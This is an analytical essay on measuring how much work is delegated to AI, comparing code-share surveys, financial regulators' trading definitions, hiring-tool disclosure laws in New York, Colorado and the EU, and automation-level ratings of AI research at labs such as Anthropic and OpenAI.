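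Sonar also charts the share rising from 6% in 2023 to 19% in 2024, 42% in 2025, 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. All five figures come from one survey, whose respondents recalled the first two years and predicted the last two. The next edition, *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, put the share at 65%, as the earlier respondents had predicted. In its summary, Sonar says that AI "writes" this code, but if it kept its old question, the 65% includes code that people wrote with significant help from AI.

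Between May and July 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. Its *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, agents fully generated about 47% of the code, while developers wrote about 38% with some AI assistance and about 27% without any.

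These three figures add up to 112%. JetBrains explains that respondents chose ranges, such as 1–20% or 81–99%, and that it averaged the midpoints. For a developer whose code is 90% agent-written, 5% assisted and 5% manual, JetBrains would record 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111%. It discarded answers as unrealistic only if their lowest possible total was above 150% or their highest possible total was below 80%.

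Scaling the three averages down to a total of 100% gives a rough correction, which puts agent-generated code at 42% and code written by assisted developers at 34%. The 42% matches Sonar's result only by coincidence, because Sonar included assisted code. The same JetBrains answers give 42% or about 76%, depending on whether assisted code counts as AI's work.

Developers also varied widely around this average. About 22% told JetBrains that agents generated more than 80% of their code, while a group making up about 23% of the sample wrote roughly three quarters of theirs by hand. In China, Japan and South Korea, about a third of developers were above 80%, twice the proportion in Europe.

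*Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a survey that Hanover Research carried out for New Relic, a company that sells software for monitoring other software. The 200 respondents were American technology decision-makers, all managers or more senior, at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering. They estimated how much of their organisation's weekly code output AI had generated or significantly refactored (reorganised without changing what the code does), and 67% chose the range from 51% to 75%.

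The 67% is easy to misread. It is a percentage of managers, and the only information about code is the range they chose.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

| Who counted | What counts as AI's work | Out of what total | Whose work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Code that AI generated and engineers approved | All new code | Google | 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 |
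| GitHub | Pull requests that began with a detectable agent's draft | All pull requests | Users of the platform | 17% in March 2026, over 40% in September |
| Sonar | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | Code each respondent committed or contributed in 2025 | 979 developers and managers who had used AI at work | Average estimate of 42% |
| JetBrains | Code that agents fully generated | Code each respondent produced for work in the previous month | Over 15,000 professional developers | Average estimate of about 47% |
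| New Relic | Code that AI generated or significantly refactored | The organisation's weekly code output | 200 American managers at larger companies using AI | 67% of managers chose 51–75% |

The figures 75%, 40%, 42% and 47% measure different things, so their average, 51%, is not a share of any one quantity. One is a share of a company's code, another is a share of pull requests, and the other two are averages of what people believe about their own work. The figures also date from different times between 2025 and September 2026, a period in which every repeated count rose quickly. EconoTimes concludes that averaging such figures would not produce a share for the industry, and that this share remains unmeasured.

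Even the two developer surveys give the average developer's share rather than AI's share of all code. In that average, someone who adds 100 lines counts as much as someone who adds 1,000. Suppose AI wrote 900 of one developer's 1,000 lines and 10 of another's 100. The two shares, 90% and 10%, average 50%, although AI wrote 83% of the code. If developers who use agents heavily also produce more code than others, these averages will underestimate AI's share of all code.

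The companies that publish these numbers also have a commercial interest in them. Google sells AI, GitHub sells a coding assistant, and the three companies behind the surveys sell tools to software teams. Their interest is a reason to want full definitions, but it doesn't show that any of the counts is wrong.

### Change within one definition

Comparing a count with an earlier count of the same kind works much better. Google's share tripled between 2024 and April 2026, and GitHub's more than doubled in six months. Declared AI involvement in the 5,682 open-source projects rose from 0.48% of commits in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Over the whole year, it came to 17,279 of 589,798 commits. These counts of how much AI does differ by a factor of more than ten, but they all rose.

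GitHub's monthly figures rose from 17% to 40% over the six months from March to September. That is an average of about 0.13 percentage points a day, close to the 0.1% steps in the software company example. The cumulative change is obvious in the monthly figures, and to that extent the objection from counting is right about code.

However, a trend is reliable only if the method behind it stays consistent. Suppose AI's true share of pull requests stays at 50%, but a platform detects half of the agents' pull requests in March and four fifths of them in September. Its published share will rise from 25% to 40% with no change in delegation. Declarations have the same weakness, since developers may become more willing to admit that they used AI, or their tools may begin to add the declaration automatically.

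The remedy is to recalculate the old figures under the new rules. EconoTimes reports that GitHub did this for pushes, the uploads of new code to its platform, applying matching definitions and a 12-month window to 2024 and 2025 before comparing them with 2026. Better detection could explain part of the rise in pull requests. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, because the number of detected requests increased sixfold and GitHub itself describes a surge in the use of agents.

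### Why more code did not become equally more software

Whether AI's share of code reflects its share of useful work is a separate question. The best evidence on it comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). The paper uses records from Jellyfish that cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries, and progress on tasks in Jira, a program that many teams use to track their work.

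Chen and Stratton estimated the effects of AI tools using differences in when firms adopted them. Their staggered difference-in-differences design compares the change at firms that have adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that have not yet adopted it. Suppose weekly commits rise from 100 to 130 at a firm that adopts a coding agent, and from 100 to 110 at one that waits. Under this method, 10 of the extra 30 commits count as growth that would have happened anyway, and the other 20 count as the agent's effect.

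This works only if both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. A firm that bought agents because it was about to expand would break that assumption. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the difference in timing comes from how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which plausibly has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

They estimate that coding assistants, which suggest code as a person works, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, although only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by an estimated 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three effects were significant.

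Finished work hardly changed. Chen and Stratton counted the Jira tasks that teams completed, as well as whole projects or features. A task is generally completed once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether tasks had become bigger, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each one would take an engineer, and found no sign that they had.

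Review seems to have delayed the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. If the same people have to check 30% more code, and more of it needs correcting, writing it faster does not get it finished much sooner. Employment did not change significantly either. For agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in the firms' total staff, but a fall of up to 13.8% among engineers remains possible.

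These results make AI's share of a firm's code harder to interpret. Suppose people at a firm write 100 lines a day, and the firm adopts an agent that writes another 30. AI's share of the code rises from zero to 23%, even though people still write 100 lines a day and customers may see little more finished software. Someone who saw only the 23% on a dashboard might conclude that the firm had handed over almost a quarter of its programming.

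Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when agents drafted 17% of pull requests on GitHub. The effect on finished work could be larger now, for example if firms have stopped relying on people for review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

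A firm that makes this change may give up more control than it did when agents began to write its code, because the reviewer decides what goes into the product. But its share of AI-written code would stay the same. A less formal version of this change may be happening too, since only 48% of respondents to Sonar's survey completely agreed that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it.

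### Three kinds of computer trading

Financial firms handed work to computers long before software companies did, and regulators have had time to write definitions. The broadest category, algorithmic trading, covers any trade in which a computer program sets some details of the order, such as its timing, price or size. This includes trades that a person decided to make. A pension fund manager, for example, may decide to buy a million shares and leave a program to split the purchase into thousands of small orders over the day.

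A count of high-frequency trades is a poor guide to how much trading AI directs. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on speed. Firms place their computers next to the exchange's, send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, and often hold what they buy only briefly. A firm could do all this with rules that its programmers wrote by hand. In AI-directed trading, a system that has learned from data decides what to buy or sell, and the trading can be slow. A fund could let a model choose its shares once a month and have a person type in the orders.

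A 2014 EU directive known as MiFID II draws some of these lines. It classes trading as algorithmic if a computer automatically determines details of orders with limited or no human intervention, but excludes systems that only pass orders on to a trading venue. To count as high-frequency, algorithmic trading must also use equipment designed to minimise delays, generate or execute orders without a person's involvement in each one, and send many messages. The detailed rules set that threshold at an average of at least two messages per second in one financial instrument, or four per second across all instruments on a venue.

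American regulators have worked without such a formula. In its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission noted that high-frequency trading had no clear definition and listed typical characteristics instead. Estimates of its volume varied widely but were typically at least half of all share trading.

The EU's reporting rules come closer to measuring delegation. When an investment firm reports a trade, it uses one field to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and another to identify the one responsible for execution. For the pension fund manager's purchase, a report could name a person in the first field and an algorithm in the second. A regulator can use these reports to count the two kinds of delegation separately, which would be impossible with only the overall share of algorithmic trades.

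Firms still have some choice about what to record. If a person and an algorithm both contributed to a decision, the firm names whichever had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. Suppose a trader approves each of the 200 trades that an algorithm proposes in an hour. One bank might record the trader as the decision-maker and another the algorithm, so the regulator would see a difference between two banks that work in the same way.

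### One month of trading, six different shares

In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, showed how much measurements of high-frequency trading depend on the method. ESMA applied different methods to the same data, which covered trading in 100 shares from nine EU countries in May 2013. The results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the market, but using the same data for each method still makes the study an unusually clear test of how much the choice matters.

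ESMA identified high-frequency traders in two ways. The direct approach classified firms by their main business, so it included specialist firms and left out investment banks, even those with high-frequency trading desks. The other approach, based on the lifetime of orders, classed a firm as a high-frequency trader in a particular share if the fastest tenth of its changes and cancellations took less than a tenth of a second. This included the banks, but it also counted their slower trades in the same share. ESMA therefore treated the direct estimate as a lower bound and the lifetime estimate as a likely upper bound.

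| High-frequency traders' share of | By main business | By lifetime of orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

The proportion rises down each column because high-frequency firms make many small trades and cancel a great many orders before anyone accepts them. All six figures are for the same shares in the same month.

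Suppose a regulator had decided beforehand to step in once high-frequency traders accounted for half of the market. Under both approaches, their share was below half by value and by number of trades, but above half by number of orders. As with the job applications earlier, the choice of measure depends on what the regulator is worried about. Orders matter most if the worry is that too many messages will overload an exchange's systems, while value traded is more relevant to who is on the other side of investors' trades.

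Counting AI-directed trades is harder still, because the EU's transaction reports identify an algorithm without recording whether it learned from data or follows fixed rules. Patent applications provide indirect evidence. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that the share of applications related to algorithmic trading that had AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to over 50% in every year since 2020. That suggests where developers were putting their effort, but a firm may never use what it patents, and a single patented system could carry out millions of trades.

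*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 55% of firms' AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered the whole financial sector and counted use cases, so an AI system that sorts customers' emails counts as much as one that trades all day.

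Regulators could add a field to transaction reports for algorithms that learn from data. They would then have to decide how to classify trades by a bank that forecasts prices with AI but acts on the forecasts using a fixed rule, such as "buy if the forecast is 2% above today's price". A person wrote the rule, but the AI forecast determines when the bank buys.

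## Surveys and legal disclosures: hiring decisions

Hiring decisions are much harder to count than trades or computer code, the other examples in the objection from counting. A trade happens at a single moment, and in the EU the firm's report has a field for the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. Filling a job takes weeks, and software may choose who sees the advertisement, screen the applications, rank those that remain, score recorded interviews and suggest a salary. Several vendors may supply these tools, each with its own records, and no exchange collects the results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, write that applicants often deal with human decision-makers as well as several connected tools, and that some bypass the tools through informal channels.

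Perhaps for these reasons, nobody seems to have published AI's share of hiring decisions, as Google does for code. The public evidence consists of surveys on whether employers use AI and disclosures that a few laws require employers to make.

### One job and 1,000 applicants

In the earlier hiring example, AI made the final decision on 90% of the applications but made none of the hires. That example left out the stages in between. Suppose instead that 1,000 people apply for one job, and an AI system, a recruiter and a manager divide the work as follows.

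| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening 1,000 applications | Rejects 800 and passes 200 | Nothing |
| Choosing 20 of the 200 to interview | Puts the 12 it ranks highest on the shortlist | A recruiter reads the other 188, adds 8 and rejects 180 |
| Interviews and offer | Nothing | A manager interviews all 20, makes one offer and rejects 19 |

AI made 800 of the 999 rejections, or 80%. It filled 12 of the 20 places on the shortlist, or 60%. It made none of the offers. Across all stages, AI made 1,012 of the 1,220 decisions to keep or reject an applicant, or 83%.

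A fifth figure, the share of rejections that the recruiter would not have made herself, would not be in the log. Perhaps 700 of the 800 people whom AI rejected lacked a licence that the job requires, and the recruiter would have rejected them too. AI then changed the result for at most the other 100, or 10% of the rejections. To calculate this figure, the employer would have to know what the recruiter would have done with applications she never saw.

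Suppose the employer makes the screen slightly stricter for each new vacancy, so that AI rejects 801 of 1,000 applicants, then 802, and so on. AI's share of rejections rises by 0.1 percentage points each time. Its share of offers stays at 0%, even for the last vacancy, where AI rejects 999 people and the manager makes an offer to the only one left. A regulator who tracked offers would therefore see no change. Tracking rejections would show every step, but the regulator still couldn't tell from the numbers when the manager had stopped having a real choice.

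### What employers say in surveys

SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents worked in HR functions that used AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. The report gives the sample as 1,908 people in the main text and 1,722 in the methodology, and SHRM did not weight the answers to represent employers in general. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

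The 27% covers very different uses. Common ones include extracting details from résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements, while matching candidates to jobs is among the more advanced. An employer whose software only schedules interviews counts the same as one whose software rejects 800 people.

An earlier edition, SHRM's *2024 Talent Trends Survey Artificial Intelligence Findings* (2024), separated these uses. It asked organisations that already used AI in recruiting, interviewing or hiring what they used it for, allowing several answers. Nearly two thirds used it to help write job descriptions and about one third to review or screen résumés. WebTimeClock's *How HR Uses AI in 2025* quotes 44% for screening from SHRM's next survey. If those proportions also held among the 27% in December 2025, about 9% to 12% of organisations in the sample were screening résumés with AI.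 This rough estimate combines three surveys, and screening can mean highlighting relevant experience for a recruiter without rejecting anyone.

Official statistics contain even less information about hiring. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau began asking about AI use in 15 business functions, including human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from about 117,000 businesses, with a response rate of around 10%. It reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among firms using AI, the three most common functions were sales and marketing, strategy and business development, and IT, which came third at 41%. HR was not in the top three,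 so at most about 7% of all firms (41% of 18%) used AI in HR.

That is less than a fifth of SHRM's 39% for about the same time. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. The Census Bureau's survey represents all American employers outside farming, including very small firms with no HR staff, while SHRM asked only people who work in HR. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a wider gap for AI use in general, where one survey put it at 18% of firms and another, weighted by employment, at 78%.

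Polls of hiring managers give the highest figures. In a poll of 1,000 American hiring managers for Resume Genius, which sells résumé software, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring or recruiting (Bramwell 2026, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) describes another national survey. The 73% is a share of hiring managers, not of employers as the headline says, and one large employer may have hundreds of hiring managers.

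In the same survey, 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. Of the questions in these surveys, this one comes closest to measuring whether AI decides, but it doesn't measure the share of decisions AI makes, because a manager whose system rejects 1% of applicants and one whose system rejects 80% could both say yes.

The 65% is also hard to reconcile with a survey by Avature, which sells recruiting software. Only 8% of its respondents trusted AI to make hiring decisions without human oversight. The surveys asked different people, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But some of the people who let AI reject applicants may not think of an early rejection as a hiring decision. Bramwell's article similarly describes AI as mainly supporting administrative and early-stage tasks, not replacing human decision-making. In the example, AI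 turned away 800 people at that early stage. Respondents could say that AI decides nothing or that it decides most cases, depending on whether they are thinking only of the offer or of the screening.

### New York's disclosure law

A law can require all employers to use one definition. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

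The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

If every employer with such a tool published an audit, we could at least count the employers. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024; not the philosopher Crispin Wright) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers chose mainly employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans towards professional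 jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Wright and colleagues explain that the roughly 95% of employers with no published audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Such an employer may have no automated hiring tool, may have one that it considers outside the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. They call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law. They therefore could not determine how many employers were required to comply, although they could count those that did.

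Only 26 employers replied to follow-up emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. At least one of the 18 audit reports, from another employer, included a long disclaimer that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool as the law defines it.

In a longer search, from July 2023 to early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The rise from 18 reports to 44 does not show that delegation more than doubled, because the second team searched for over a year and did not limit itself to a fixed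 list of employers.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost more than a fine from the city. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. They report that auditors in a companion study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

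### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called the enforcement ineffective. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department.

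The city checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. Because these are only potential violations, and some may concern the same company, they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and by the American Civil Liberties Union. The city had therefore checked only employers that had already published audits, so a count based on its check would miss any employer that had privately decided its tool was exempt.

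The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to study why it received so few complaints. But applicants can hardly complain about tools they haven't been told about. As long as the city relies on complaints, the number of tools on public record will depend mostly on what employers choose to disclose.

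### A vague word inside the count

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". "Substantially" is vague in the same way as "in charge". If a score that makes up 40% of an applicant's total is substantial help, it is hard to believe that one that makes up 39.9% is not.

The city's rules replace the vague word with three tests. A tool is covered if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Someone who knew the weights could apply the second test exactly, but the weights are part of the employer's procedure, not the software. Wright and colleagues note that two employers using identical models could have different legal status, depending on how much influence each gives the model.

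Suppose one employer gives an AI score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and experience 25%. Under the second test it needs an audit. Another employer buys the same software and uses weights of 34%, 36% and 30%. It needs no audit and is no longer counted, although AI matters only slightly less to its decisions.

The first employer might also be able to drop out of the count without changing any decisions. If it combined the interview and experience into one criterion called "human assessment", that criterion would have a weight of 60%, and AI's 40% would no longer be the largest. If a manager looks at the AI score and then decides, there are no written weights to check. The employer has to judge how much the score influenced her, and its lawyers may advise it to judge cautiously.

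The number of published audits is exact, but it depends on a vague judgement, because each employer first decides whether "substantially assist" describes its own practice. Anyone who counts audits to find out whether people still make the hiring decisions is therefore relying on each employer's own answer to a version of that question.

This problem is more serious than the one with code. Google's unexplained definition affects only one company's figure, and the trend is still informative if Google keeps the definition the same. Under Local Law 144, thousands of employers can each interpret the definition differently and change their interpretation after talking to a lawyer, so the number of audits could fall while AI's role in hiring grew.

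### Newer wording in Colorado and the EU

Colorado has changed the wording of its AI legislation since it passed a broad law in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including those about jobs. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law excludes clerical uses and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

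This is probably broader than New York's second test. An AI score weighted at 34% would not meet that test if the interview counted for 36%, but it would be hard to call the score trivial. Still, the employer has to decide whether the output affected the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the new wording requires an actual effect, not just a potential one, and that the law doesn't automatically exempt decisions that a person reviews. But if a reviewer looks at every output along with the underlying information and judges independently, the employer might argue that the system had no material influence. Testing that argument would require knowing what the reviewer would have decided without the system, as in the case of the recruiter and the 700 unlicensed applicants.

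The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to a list of uses, which ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports includes recruitment, selection, promotion and dismissal. An employer therefore starts with what a system is used for, not with how much weight its score carries. But the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts a listed system that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so most systems that score applicants should still count as high-risk. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for these listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

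### Tighter definitions and compulsory logs

A defender of the objection could reply that this shows only that lawmakers chose poor definitions. Lawmakers could instead require employers to report how many applicants a system rejected before any person opened their applications. In the example that number is 800, whatever weight the employer thinks it gives to AI. A public register could list every employer's figure for each year.

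Gerchick and colleagues recommend central repositories and standard formats for the New York audits, partly because some employers and auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. Without the earlier figures, nobody can follow a trend. Colorado's law will require employers to keep records for at least three years and, within 30 days of a decision against someone, to tell that person what role the technology played. The law won't require employers to count these cases, but a legislature could add that requirement.

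A company could get around the new definition by having someone open each of the 800 applications for five seconds before confirming the rejection. This would take 67 minutes and reduce the reported number from 800 to zero. A stricter law could count only reviews that involve real consideration. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review", which applies when people ask for a decision to be reconsidered, requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the relevant evidence and "does not default to the system output".

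Whether a reviewer is defaulting to the AI's recommendations is a matter of degree. Someone who agrees with the system 95% of the time may be copying it, or may have checked each case carefully and found that it was usually right. Experiments can measure how much AI advice sways people who screen applicants, but they cannot establish how much influence is too much. A regulator could require at least two minutes per application and use logs to check who complied, but it would have to explain why extending a review from 119 to 120 seconds moves the decision from the AI to a person.

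Even with better logs, the choice between 80%, 60% and 0% would still depend on whether the worry is about applications that nobody reads or about who picks the company's staff.

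## Ratings of how far the AI decides: research labs and chatbot conversations

Most counts of delegation sort items into AI's work and people's work, so they miss differences of degree, such as how closely a reviewer follows an AI system's advice. An alternative is to grade each piece of work by how much of it AI does and how closely a person directs it. AI companies have begun to grade their own research this way. They have a particular reason to, because the work they delegate includes building the next generation of AI. One of them, Anthropic, also publishes a simpler classification of people's conversations with its AI, Claude.

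### The scale from AL0 to AL5

The scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is an American database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. The occupation closest to a researcher at an AI company has tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything the researcher does. Epoch AI therefore wrote a list of more than sixty tasks for AI research and development (R&D) alone, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running the training and the tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

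Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI systems automate it. These ratings are now usually called automation levels, written AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The same work in the same way as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
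| AL3, collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the parts together |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, starting from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale can distinguish between cases where AI wrote the same share of the code. Two engineers might each add a file that AI wrote entirely. One specified every function and chose between the alternatives, while the other asked for a feature and approved what came back. AI's share of the code is 100% in both cases, but the first is AL3 and the second is AL4.

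The drawback is that someone has to judge what counts as a large part of a task, or as close direction. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to find better methods. The levels also only rank the amount of delegation. AL4 is not twice as much delegation as AL2, so an average level of 3.2 would have no clear meaning. It makes more sense to report the share of work at or above a given level.

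That share depends on how finely the list divides the work. Epoch AI split a task if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times, and it made finer divisions where the work calls for research judgement. Suppose AI leads 15 of the 60 tasks on a list, or 25%. Splitting five of those 15 into three tasks each would raise AI's share to 25 of 70, or 36%, though nobody would have handed over any more work.

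### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track three things: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic created an R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's levels.

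The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model development tasks. It sorted them into 542 task types at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

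The sample averages about 40 tasks for each of the 378 lowest-level categories, and rare kinds of work will have fewer. Some rare work matters a great deal. An AI company, for example, may decide only a few times a year whether to begin a very large training run.

Turning several hundred ratings into one percentage also requires weights, and the choice of weights can change the result even when the ratings stay the same. Suppose a lab's staff spend 70 hours a week on writing code, which AI leads, 20 hours on running experiments, which is at AL3, and 10 hours on choosing research directions, which is at AL2. If the three categories count equally, AI leads 33% of the work. If they are weighted by hours, AI leads 70%. If the lab decides that choosing directions is worth as much as the other two categories together, and weights those two by hours, AI leads 39%.

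Hours are an awkward weight in any case, because people spend less time on coding once AI writes most of the code. Coding would then count for less just as AI came to do most of it.

A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects more broadly that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes which work a company does. As with agents' pull requests on GitHub, some of what agents do may be extra work that nobody handed over.

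### One company at three cut-offs

The results below combine the index with Anthropic's code share, which counts the code that the company merges into its main codebase. The code share comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

| What the figure covers | Share at Anthropic | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
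| R&D work at "AI collaborates" or above (AL3 to AL5) | Over 90% | August 2026 |
| R&D work that "AI leads" (AL4) | About 26%, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| R&D work that is fully autonomous (AL5) | None of the work measured | August 2026 |
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 90% | November 2026 |

By subtraction, more than 64% of the work was at exactly AL3 and less than 10% at AL2 or below. If work counts as delegated from AL3 up, delegation at Anthropic looks nearly complete. If the cut-off is AL4, delegation is about a quarter complete, and if it is AL5, delegation has not begun. All three descriptions are true of the same month's work, so people can quote the index accurately either to alarm the public or to reassure it.

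The reason for asking can narrow the choice of cut-off. AL4 is the natural cut-off for someone who wants to know whether people still make the decisions during a task, since at AL3 they do. AL5 suits someone who wants to know whether a person still approves the result. AL3 is a better cut-off for measuring dependence, because a lab with over 90% of its work at AL3 or above might do badly in a drill without AI, even if its staff now direct the work carefully.

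The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is also harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a task moves from AL3 to AL4 when AI does more than half of it, and that in a quarter of the categories AI did 45% of the work in February and 55% in August. The share that AI leads would rise from zero to 25%, although AI's part in those categories grew by only ten percentage points. Its part could then grow from 55% to 95% without changing the index. Varying the cut-off is a useful check, as varying the pass mark was for the drill. If the shares at AL2, AL3 and AL4 all changed a lot between the two months, AI's part changed across the work as a whole. If only one share did, many tasks probably crossed the same cut-off.

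### Shares near 100%

The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes has also risen, from over 80% in May 2026 (reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) to over 90% by November. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the wider trend as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

This measure is close to its maximum, so it can hardly register further change, a problem statisticians call a ceiling effect. Suppose AI writes 98% of a company's code, and the engineers let it choose which bugs to fix, then a year later which features to build. Each step hands over more than the last 2% of the coding would, but AI's share of the code could stay at 98% throughout. Pistillo and colleagues think measures of this type are saturated or soon will be.

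Part of the problem is presentation. A rise in AI's share of the code from 90% to 99% sounds smaller than the equivalent fall in people's share from 10% to 1%. A company that published people's share to one decimal place could show changes for longer than one that publishes "over 90%". Neither figure can show further change once AI writes all the code.

OpenAI uses a measure with no maximum. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) added up the time that coding agents ran across the company's research organisation, converted it into eight-hour workdays and compared it with the workdays of the staff. Until June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent workdays for every human one. Pistillo and colleagues quote a ratio of 5.7 from OpenAI's follow-up in November.

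Agents account for 76% of the total time worked by agents and people when the ratio is 3.1, and 85% when it is 5.7. If the ratio grew to 57, their share would be 98%, and it could barely increase after that even if the ratio kept rising.

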